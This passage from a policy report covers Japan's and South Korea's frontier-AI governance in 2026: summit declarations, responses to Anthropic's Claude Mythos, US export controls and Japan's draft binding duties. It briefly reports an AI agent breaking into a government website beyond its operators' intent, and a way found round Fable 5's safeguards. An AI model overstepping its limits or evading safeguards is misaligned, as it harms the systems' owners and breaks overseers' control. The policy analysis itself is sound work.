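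South Korea endorsed the declaration along with 89 other countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list of endorsers names governments and not their delegates, so it does not show who spoke for South Korea or what they asked for. Japan also endorsed the text, as did China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States. With such a range of supporters, signing is even weaker evidence of a government's view of frontier risk than it was in Paris.

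### The New Delhi declaration and the companies' commitments

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes. Under one of them, "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

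They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, which could help countries that have no testing institute. For example, an official there could use a ready-made set of questions on dangerous chemistry to test a model that local hospitals were about to use, if someone had contributed such a set. But developers do not have to use the collection, and the declaration does not set a test result at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

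India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, voluntary promises that Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts among the summit's tangible results. The declaration records no company promises, and the only company news in Takaichi's message concerned the Indian firm. Neither text indicates that Japanese or South Korean firms added to what Naver and Samsung had promised in Seoul.

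Some of the more concrete cooperation in New Delhi concerned supply chains. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of semiconductors and counter China's AI efforts. Japan and South Korea were already members.

### What had disappeared since Seoul

| | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | Ministers planned proposals, and companies promised to set their own | None | None |
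| Testing before release | Companies promised it, and ministers backed outside testing | No promise | No promise, but a shared collection of tools |
| Deadline for safety work | The Paris summit | None | None |
| Severe harms named | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | None | None |
| Earlier safety commitments | Built on Bletchley | "Noted" | Not mentioned |

The loss of deadlines was especially damaging to the other promises. In Seoul, governments could at least expect to be asked in Paris what had happened to the thresholds. The Paris statement neither mentioned the thresholds nor set a new date, so no one had a reason to ask at later summits.

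Most of the language that disappeared after Seoul was language that governments had drafted together. The speeches changed much less, because neither Kishida nor Yoon had mentioned catastrophic harm in Seoul and later speakers had little to drop. Yoon did put safety first among his goals, in the remarks published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but Yoo's speech in Paris did not.

### How much the hosts explain

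The hosts clearly had a large influence on what delegates discussed. France wanted a summit about opportunity, and India chose themes that suited countries with little access to AI. The organisers in Paris also put Yoo in a session on sustainability, where it was natural to speak about electricity.

Countries attending the Paris summit had little room to change its statement once they arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went out to EU delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. If Japan or South Korea had wanted thresholds in it, their diplomats would have had to argue for them during the private drafting. They may have tried and failed, but no official readout or press report described here shows that they tried.

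Guest countries still choose what they say and can publicly object to a text, as Britain did. Neither Takaichi in New Delhi nor, on the newspaper's account, Yoo in Paris asked what had happened to the Seoul promises. South Korea was better placed to ask because it had co-hosted the summit that produced them. Japan could easily accept the turn towards innovation because it matched the national policy that the Japanese scholar Tagui Ichikawa describes in a CSIS paper.

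Japan's later meetings with the same hosts suggest its silence was not a settled position. On 1 April 2026, Takaichi and Macron agreed that they needed to cooperate more closely against safety and security risks from AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). They also promised to build on the Paris summit's work on inclusive AI, and Macron backed the plan for a summit in Japan. The ministry also reported that in July a Japanese vice-minister discussed that plan and the risks of frontier AI with a British minister, around the time of the UN's first meeting on AI governance.

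The change is clearest in Japan's dealings with India. In a joint statement that July, the two governments recognised that frontier AI's advanced cyber abilities could strengthen defenders but also created a risk of misuse. They agreed to cooperate more closely on AI safety and on using AI for cybersecurity, especially to protect critical infrastructure, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Five months earlier, both had endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". India's role as host can't fully explain that omission, since India was willing to discuss the danger by July. But Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview in between, and its hacking abilities gave both governments a new reason to raise the subject.

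## How both governments responded to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Large cyberattacks had been a special concern at Bletchley, so Mythos was a test of how seriously Japan and South Korea took that part of the agenda. Both governments acted within weeks. They focused mainly on protecting computer systems and getting access to the model, and from June South Korea also pushed harder to build its own.

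### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Such discoveries help defenders fix software, but they can also help attackers break in. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block attackers, so it withheld the model from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

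Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected bank. UK AISI later found that a newer version of the model finished the attack in six of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This was little reassurance to governments, because it meant a second company already had a model with similar abilities.

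Anthropic had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and holding back a model that lacked adequate safeguards was the kind of decision signatories had agreed to make. But the company also decided who could use the model, and none of the launch partners it named was Japanese or South Korean.

### Japan's emergency measures, April to June

Japan began with its banks. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the National Cybersecurity Office. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she called the danger "a threat that is already upon us". Financial firms are closely connected and trade in real time, so an attack on one could quickly damage confidence in the others. The banks told her that each could find out only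 so much on its own.

Katayama proposed a working group that she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for the financial sector. Unlike Glasswing's members, the group did not have access to Claude Mythos.

A reporter asked whether the group would discuss restricting such AI. Katayama replied that this was undecided and that restrictions might not be possible, because developers could release future systems freely, as with Linux. The same systems might also help defenders. Her doubt was reasonable for models with public weights but applied less to Mythos, which only Anthropic and its partners could run.

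On 12 May Katayama discussed Mythos with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. She expected the United States to share what it had learned from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Financial Services Agency's record of her press conference that day. She thought China could match such abilities within six months or a year, and that Western partners had to stop "non-like-minded parties" from turning them into weapons. A week later, G7 finance ministers meeting in Paris agreed to exchange more information on frontier models such as Mythos, according to the agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026).

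Prime Minister Takaichi widened the response beyond finance, telling her ministers on 12 May to put cybersecurity measures in place as soon as possible (Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026)). Two days later, Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling LDP's work on cybersecurity, gave her a proposal for stronger measures. She told him that finding vulnerabilities was "a race against time" (Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026)). Taira wanted American technology companies involved in the response (Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026)).

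The financial working group also met for the first time on 14 May. Its 36 members included the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, Kentaro Okasaka of Reuters reported. The AI companies knew the models best, and the banks needed their help. But the AI companies also had an interest in how the government described the danger and whether it responded with software patches or rules for AI developers.

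On 18 May Japanese ministries adopted a package for critical infrastructure in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. They named it Project YATA-Shield. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Countermeasure Package (Project YATA-Shield) and Alerts to Related Organisations* describes measures for each group involved.

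- **Software vendors** should use advanced AI to find flaws before they release a product, and give customers patches quickly afterwards.
- **Infrastructure operators** should assess new vulnerabilities and apply patches promptly, starting with the most dangerous.
- **Government bodies** should do the same, and auditors would check their progress.
- **The government** would work more closely with foreign agencies and large technology companies, train more specialists and have J-AISI provide technical support.

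Nine agencies sent operators a joint notice the same day. They asked company leaders to treat security as a necessary investment, keep backups, control who could access their systems, and plan how to keep operating if an attack succeeded. Ministries would check whether operators had done so. The agencies worded all of this as requests and did not mention penalties.

The agencies cited the British institute's tests as evidence about Mythos. They also drew on American advice to prepare to disconnect important systems from outside networks and keep services running. The notice does not cite J-AISI as a source of evidence, and J-AISI then had little capacity to test models itself. Relying on Britain was sensible in an emergency, but it also shows that Japan did not have enough testing capacity of its own when a more dangerous model arrived.

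The financial working group considered shutting down financial systems during an attack (Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*). If attackers found a flaw in a bank's payment software before a patch existed, the bank could disconnect the software until it had one. This would inconvenience customers but might keep the attackers out. In June the chair of Japan's bank lobby warned the public that banks might have to suspend cash machines and online banking (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026).

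The transport ministry passed similar requests to its own operators on 28 May. On 3 June, the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, announced that the Japanese government had access to Mythos Preview, according to PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*. Officials planned to use it with software vendors as part of YATA-Shield. PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense* reports that the National Cybersecurity Office had been in contact with Anthropic and the US government since April.

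### South Korea's search for access, April to June

By late April, South Korea was also openly seeking to join Project Glasswing. Critics warned that countries outside the programme could be "fully exposed" to hacking with AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee called for a national strategy that combined budgets, trained staff and dedicated bodies to carry it out.

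While waiting for Mythos, the science ministry planned in May to run simulated attacks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less powerful Anthropic model already on sale, and share the vulnerabilities they revealed with South Korean experts, DigitalToday reported. The ministry was also preparing a memorandum with Anthropic. Some South Korean companies had joined OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders.

South Korea's entry into that OpenAI programme seems to have helped revive interest in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. SK Telecom, an investor in Anthropic, had dropped an earlier attempt to join but tried again around the start of June, according to *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium* (Ko, 2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve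 months, possibly without safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The science ministry confirmed the next day that it had joined through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the public body that responds to hacking incidents, Reuters reported. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom also joined, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. KISA expected to receive Mythos Preview and related security tools (The Korea Times, 2026).

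Japan and South Korea were in much the same position by early June. Japan had done more to tell banks and infrastructure operators what to prepare for. South Korea had a legal duty covering frontier AI in force under Article 32, but the science ministry's reported response relied on access and defence instead.

### The export control of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5, a version of the same model with strong safeguards, to the general public. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

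The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. The company called this minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials instead acted because they feared a group linked to China had gained access. On either account, South Korea had not caused the order and could not have prevented it.

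Nam reported that KISA, Samsung and SK Telecom lost access less than two weeks after gaining it. They may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. A science ministry official said the government was checking the facts and discussing its response under the Office of National Security.

American users also got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the US Commerce Department cleared the model for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations. When the US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with it to return Mythos 5 to Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners.

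*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A legal note on Mondaq warned that export controls could reach any software that automatically sent data to a restricted model. A bank could therefore lose part of its defences because a supplier had built its security product on an American model.

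The episode lasted less than three weeks, and there is no sign that it led to a successful attack on either country. But it was unusually clear evidence of dependence, because it showed that even an ally Anthropic had approved could lose a defensive tool in an evening.

### Japan's revised AI Basic Plan

While the controls were still in force, Japan published a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan, only six months after the Cabinet approved the first. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government highlighted the growing risk of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Mythos in mind. It planned to work more closely with foreign government agencies and AI developers to counter the misuse of AI. The draft also included support for technology that detects AI-generated content, as part of a wider effort against disinformation. The public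 could comment before the Cabinet voted on the revision.

The capabilities of frontier models led Japan to revise the plan sooner than it might have otherwise, which suggests its government did not ignore them. The additions on misuse also fit the frontier-risk agenda better than the plan's work on disinformation does, though misuse does not include loss of control.

The promise to work with developers also depends on their consent. If a developer declined to share a model as powerful as Mythos, Japan could still only make requests and give advice under the AI Promotion Act.

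Days after an American order cut off foreign users, Japan's government proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. That may have been the practical choice for a country with no model of comparable strength, and the draft proposal was probably well advanced before the order came.

On 31 July, the Japanese government's cybersecurity headquarters adopted common security standards for critical infrastructure and included YATA-Shield in its annual plan, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. By August, Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic on AI defences, as Amari (2026) reported in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*.

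### South Korea's drive for home-grown AI

South Korean officials instead concluded from the events of June that a foreign government could cut off access to the best models at any time, so South Korea needed models of its own. Seo reported that in July, President Lee Jae Myung wanted the country to prepare as if it would lose access to Mythos.

On 16 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a briefing chaired by Lee that South Korea would try to build an AI model for cybersecurity by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that developers would train the country's existing models further on security data. By August, ZDNet Korea was covering the competition among companies in a series called "K-Mythos". One article in the series, *Anthropic Pulls the Trigger* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026), described models that could find vulnerabilities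 and carry out parts of an attack themselves.

The existing models come mainly from the national AI foundation model project, the contest that eliminated Naver's group in January. The government supplies chips to the selected companies, which develop their models with South Korean technology.

A specialised model would cost less to build than a Korean rival to Mythos, and it could still be useful. In tests after the June order, Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the flaws described in the Amazon report. A Korean model of similar strength could check hospital or power-company software for similar flaws, and the US government could not cut off access to it.

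A South Korean model trained on extra security data would probably not replace Mythos. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general coding and reasoning ability, so the extra data may do little for a model much weaker at both. In the British simulation, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Analysts told Park that South Korea would have to close gaps in software, computing capacity and large-scale training to reach the frontier.

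Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, offered an alternative to self-sufficiency. Because advanced AI needs chips, he wanted South Korea to use its strength in making them to secure continued access to American models. He also expected Washington to demand very strict cybersecurity from trusted partners, so better defences at home would help South Korea keep that access. He regarded the national project as a way to develop the industry, and thought its models would struggle to replace the world's best.

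In June, Ha Jung-woo wrote on Facebook that South Korea should keep working with other countries while building its own capabilities. He had been the first presidential secretary for AI, and before that had led an AI centre at Naver Cloud, but had left the government by the time he wrote the post. In August he returned as standing vice-chairman of the presidential AI council, a post with the rank of minister.

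At his first press conference, on 31 August, Ha warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time. "Disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities," he said, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. He wanted the country to keep its ability to make frontier models, through the existing project or by other means.

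Ha did not promise that the project would succeed. Observers were asking whether the government was evaluating the models properly, who would use them after the contest, and whether they could compete abroad, and Ha proposed reviewing whether the project was still viable and true to its purpose. He also wanted quicker approval for AI data centres. His stated concerns were national capability and obstacles to industry. Nam reported no proposal from him for testing or limiting a dangerous Korean model.

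That omission matters because a model trained to find vulnerabilities could also help attackers. If the model met all three criteria for high-performance AI, its developer would have to manage the risks under Article 32. But the companies in the national project are probably far below the compute threshold, and further training on security data would add comparatively little compute. South Korea could therefore fund a model for its hacking ability without any frontier duty applying to it. The bill on high-risk models that Kim Sung-won and other lawmakers introduced in August could close this gap if it became law.

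### What each government meant by security

Both governments were responding to a severe risk in 2026, since a large cyberattack using a frontier model is one of the harms on the frontier-risk agenda. Most of their measures, however, were ordinary cyber defence, such as patches and backups. These protect a bank against human hackers as well as Mythos, but they do not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

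South Korea's actions in the autumn show how the subjects merged. In late October the government raised its cyber alert for private companies after two critical flaws were found in PHP, a programming language used by most websites. Lawmakers complained that it had acted too slowly, and companies had to install the patches themselves, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea raises alert over global PHP flaw* (2026). Officials also began inspecting about 170 important private computer systems (Yonhap's *Govt. to carry out large-scale inspections into IT infrastructures*, 2026).

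The intelligence service asked more than 2,100 public bodies to check their own systems, and on 3 November Lee ordered a review of plans for a government-wide cybersecurity body. Experts said the body would need real authority (Bahk, 2026, *Korea mulls creation of cross-gov't cybersecurity command*). Flaws in PHP would have been dangerous even without AI. These steps may make the country safer from attacks that use a frontier model, but they are weak evidence that its government was trying to control such models.

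Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate problem from misuse. A South Korean model could remain available during another American export ban and still be easy to misuse. Spending on such a model would count as work on frontier risk only if the government also tested it and limited its use.

Japan focused more on how its institutions would survive an attack and on cooperating with the companies that made the models. South Korea focused more on replacing those companies, at least in part. The difference was one of degree, since Japan was also investing in domestic AI and South Korea still wanted access to foreign models.

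Both approaches can make strict regulation harder. Japan relied on Anthropic and OpenAI for advice and tools, which gave it a reason not to antagonise them. South Korea was helping to create the developers it might later have to regulate. Japan faced its conflict of interest first, in November, when it began drafting legal duties for frontier developers.

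## Japan's draft binding duties and the Paris Call of November 2026

Between 28 October and 27 November 2026, the Japanese government went from a first expert meeting to the outline of a bill with binding duties for providers of highly capable AI. On 9 November it also signed the Paris Call, an international declaration on frontier AI that mentions loss of control. South Korea, which already had a binding duty, is not on the published list of signatories.

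### Why the government reopened the AI Promotion Act

The review began as part of a programme to speed up the use of AI. On 22 October a new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, included the AI Promotion Act as one of its five topics. Akinai reported that the others included how AI fits with work reserved for licensed professions and how to treat contracts made by AI agents. The council was also asking companies which regulations hindered them.

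The Cabinet Office gave the review to a seven-person working group. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports in *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duty for High-Performance AI* that the group's founding document cites growing concern that powerful AI could seriously endanger people's lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the group. The other members are two more professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. The lawyers, Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, had helped write the February 2024 proposal for a frontier AI law, which the government did not adopt.

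At the first meeting, on 28 October, members criticised Article 16, which lets officials gather information and give advice. One member, unnamed in the minutes like the other speakers, said that voluntary information-gathering worked only in some cases and that Japan might now need to require some disclosure by law. Another noted that the article's power to analyse cases applies once someone's rights have been infringed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Another comment was that the laws for particular industries deal with AI close to the point of use, so no rules cover developing and testing models.

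The group later recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with a government investigation under Article 16. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline for AI Act Review* (2026) notes that the group did not identify the businesses or the investigation.

This weakens the main argument for the 2025 Act, that companies tell officials more when nobody forces them to. A few refusals do not show that cooperation has failed in general. But a government worried about severe risks also needs answers from the least willing companies, and the Act gave it no way to get them.

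### The draft of 11 November

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a draft that sorts AI by capability and by type of risk. Only one of the four combinations would need legally binding rules.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | New legal duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

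For example, a provider would fall under the new duties if its highly capable model gave useful help with a cyberattack, while existing law would apply if the same model ranked job applicants unfairly. This division keeps most Japanese businesses out of the new regime. It also separates the debate about severe risks from the arguments about labels and hiring software that have slowed changes to South Korea's law.

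The officials also separated companies that provide AI from people who use it. Criminal law and industry rules already deal with many misuses by users, so the group gave priority to providers. The draft had four elements:

- a duty on providers to take measures that keep AI safe from the specified risks
- reports from providers to the government
- a government power to recommend that a provider take the necessary measures
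- a government power to issue orders, with penalties for disobeying them

The meeting was closed. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported that the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year and wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it.

### What six companies told the group

The working group heard from six companies on the same day: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. It asked each company about its safety work, the rules it thought necessary, and severe risks such as cyberattacks and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI.

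Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government supervision for frontier developers only, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, so that a developer would need to do each only once. It asked Japan to count a report to the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal duty.

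That last idea would give the Hiroshima process legal weight in Japan for the first time. But nobody checks whether those reports are true, so the legal duty would add little if the government accepted one without asking for more.

Google wanted much less, advising against a rigid approach and against any duties that a company would have to meet before offering a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it published its model's weights.

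Google's limit on incident reports would reduce paperwork, but it could leave out near misses. According to Australia's government, OpenAI notified it in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *Frontier AI Enters the Regulatory Framework*). The government found the disclosure inadequate and now plans to require incident reports. If an agent entered a Japanese ministry's website in the same way but damaged nothing, Google's rule might not require anyone to report it, even though the agent had gone beyond what its operators intended.

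SB Intuitions, which develops language models for the SoftBank group, asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also worried about foreign competitors, arguing that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan.

### From the draft to the outline of a bill

Instead of gathering for its third meeting on 18 November, the working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. The outline keeps the elements of the earlier draft, with two additions. Providers would have to report when serious harm occurred, and the government could also demand information at other times. J-AISI, the Japanese safety institute, would get a larger role.

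The group also decided that penalties should be "indirect". A provider would face punishment if it failed to report or disobeyed the government afterwards, but not simply for neglecting its safeguards. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and of punishing some breaches directly, but the outline rules out direct penalties for developing or using AI.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the law's requirement to prevent cyberattacks was apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The fuller version in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) adds that operators would have to report serious incidents and that the government could punish those that disobeyed its orders. The government wants to finish the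 bill early and submit it to parliament, but Jiji gives no date.

According to a Kyodo report of 29 November, relayed by IT Home, providers would have to make their AI refuse questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to stop it from overstepping its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's servers. The bill therefore covers both misuse and a form of loss of control, for which the 2025 study group had found no applicable Japanese law.

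In the earlier example, an American model gives novices useful help in making a pathogen, and nobody has yet used it to cause harm. Under the outlined bill, the case could go as follows.

1. The provider must already have safeguards that make the model refuse such questions.
2. When researchers reveal the danger, officials demand an explanation. A provider that ignores them risks a penalty.
3. If officials find the safeguards inadequate, they recommend improvements.
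4. If the provider does not act, they order it to.
5. If it still refuses, they punish it.

Under the present Act, officials can only ask and advise. The bill would let them issue orders, though it might work slowly in an emergency. A provider that waited for an order before fixing its model would not be violating one, and the press accounts mention no power to suspend the service while officials decide.

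The severity of the penalties is also unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), up to a year in prison and inspections of company premises. Neither Jiji nor Kyodo gives these details, and the outline of 18 November left the type and size of the penalties open, so the figures need to be checked against the bill.

### Which models the bill would cover

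The working group has not decided how capable a model must be before the duties apply. Its papers compare the compute thresholds used by the EU, California and other American states. One member expected the compute needed for a given level of ability to fall, and wanted to measure capabilities as well. The November outline also refers to capability. It would cover AI able to play a central part in causing serious harm, but gives no numerical threshold. It might exempt services built for a narrow, low-risk purpose.

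A capability test could cover the small but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Developers can run the tests themselves, though a developer that tested badly might wrongly conclude that it had no duties. J-AISI could check developers' tests, which may be why the group wants to expand it. In the spring, however, the Cabinet Office judged that the institute lacked the resources to evaluate models itself. Japan could reduce the problem by using compute to decide which models need a test, and the test results to decide which need safeguards.

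Members also worried about overreach. One warned against trying to solve every problem with an AI law, and another said companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. The outline partly addresses these concerns by making the provider of the underlying model responsible for safeguards. It urges caution about placing the same duties on a company that builds a product on a model already covered by law. A bank with a chatbot based on a large American model would probably not have to repeat its supplier's safety tests.

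The outline states that foreign services used to a certain extent in Japan should "naturally" come under the rules. It does not specify how many users are enough, or how officials would enforce an order against a company with no office or assets in Japan.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. A member raised the case of a model whose developer is unknown, which might leave officials with nobody to order. Japan could regulate companies that run such a model as a service, but that would not reach an attacker who runs it on a private computer.

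The focus on services also leaves a gap for models that developers use only internally. Such a model has no Japanese users, so the duties might not apply until its release. Yet an agent can break into another company's server during training or internal tests. The 11 November draft left open how to treat research and development, but the outline a week later focused on AI service providers. South Korea's definition of a developer may create a similar gap.

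### What the Paris Call asks for

Japan accepted broader principles in Paris while the working group was still meeting. President Macron hosted talks on AI security on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many of them online. The talks produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a three-part text that builds explicitly on the Hiroshima process and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul.

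**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers promise to set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with growing autonomy and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them.

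**Accountability.** Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation. They also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Policymakers acknowledge that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage.

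The signatories of the Paris Call promise to share information and develop early warnings. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely reports of serious cyber and AI control incidents and of earlier warning signs. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is much closer to the Seoul agenda than the 2025 Paris and 2026 New Delhi declarations were. It again names severe harms, and it goes further than the Seoul ministers did on incident reporting. It also covers the internal use that Japan's bill might miss.

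The Paris Call has no deadline and no threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak. The criticism is fair, because even the promise of strict compliance depends on the standards each country adopts. The Call's effect in Japan will therefore depend largely on the bill and the standards that follow.

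### Who signed

Press reports disagreed about whether Japan had signed. Stanciuc listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to the headline of Ziegler (2026), *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI-Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, Japan's prime minister called for more AI safety but did not agree to international rules.

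The Dutch government lists nine countries that signed on 9 November: the six in Stanciuc's report, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. This list is better evidence than either press report because the Netherlands was a signatory and the list names each government and company. Stanciuc's report omits Britain and Sierra Leone as well as Japan, which also suggests that it was based on an incomplete list.

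The two accounts also differ over which companies signed. Stanciuc counted ten, including Tokyo's Sakana AI, but the official Dutch list has nine and omits Sakana. According to that list, no Japanese company signed the Paris Call, just as none had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

South Korea is on neither list. The Dutch page does not explain why and was last updated on 10 November, so France may not have invited South Korea, or Seoul may have declined or signed later. The Call credits the commitments made at the summit that South Korea co-hosted with Britain, which did sign. South Korea can join some of the technical work without signing, because it belongs to the network of testing institutes that the Call proposes using.

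The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Japan had again signed a text that its main ally had not. This signature is better evidence of Japan's position on frontier risk than the one in Paris the year before, because this declaration is about severe risks. The diplomatic harm to Japan was probably still small, since Britain and Canada also signed and there was no evidence of American retaliation.

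### Takaichi's speech and the G7 statement

Takaichi joined the Paris meeting online. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said advanced AI was creating new security challenges, including its use in cyberattacks and loss of control. She said these challenges crossed borders and required international cooperation. She also called for further discussion of how to support innovation while dealing with the risks, and repeated Japan's wish to host a summit.

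In New Delhi nine months earlier, she had specified only risks related to information security. The theme of the Paris meeting partly explains the change, since leaders invited to discuss AI security naturally talk about danger. But she also told the meeting that Japan was reviewing its AI Act and related rules, which the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, confirmed the next day. Two days after her speech, officials presented the draft with binding duties, and it covered the same two dangers.

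A meeting of the G7 digital ministers also produced a chair's statement on frontier AI safety, which included a specialist high-level group as one option for future work, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The statement is weaker evidence of Japan's position than the Paris Call, because the chair issues it and the members do not sign it. If the G7 creates the group, Japan could use it to seek the shared thresholds that the Paris Call lacks.

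### South Korea's proposals after the summer

South Korea's government had no comparable bill under way. The country's most relevant proposals, including the bill that would let the state designate high-risk models, came from individual lawmakers in the summer. Ahn reported that by 7 August, seven of the nine recent bills to amend the AI Basic Act had gone to the National Assembly's science committee and two were open for public notice. One of the bills, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI, control its access to their systems and prevent data leaks. It would not require developers to test their models.

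In November Kim Dong-won surveyed the spread of frontier AI rules abroad, including Australia's plans and the registration of developers in New York. The only South Korean rule he described was the existing duty under Article 32. That month the presidential AI committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones. The decision leaves room for a stricter Article 32 but is not a proposal for one.

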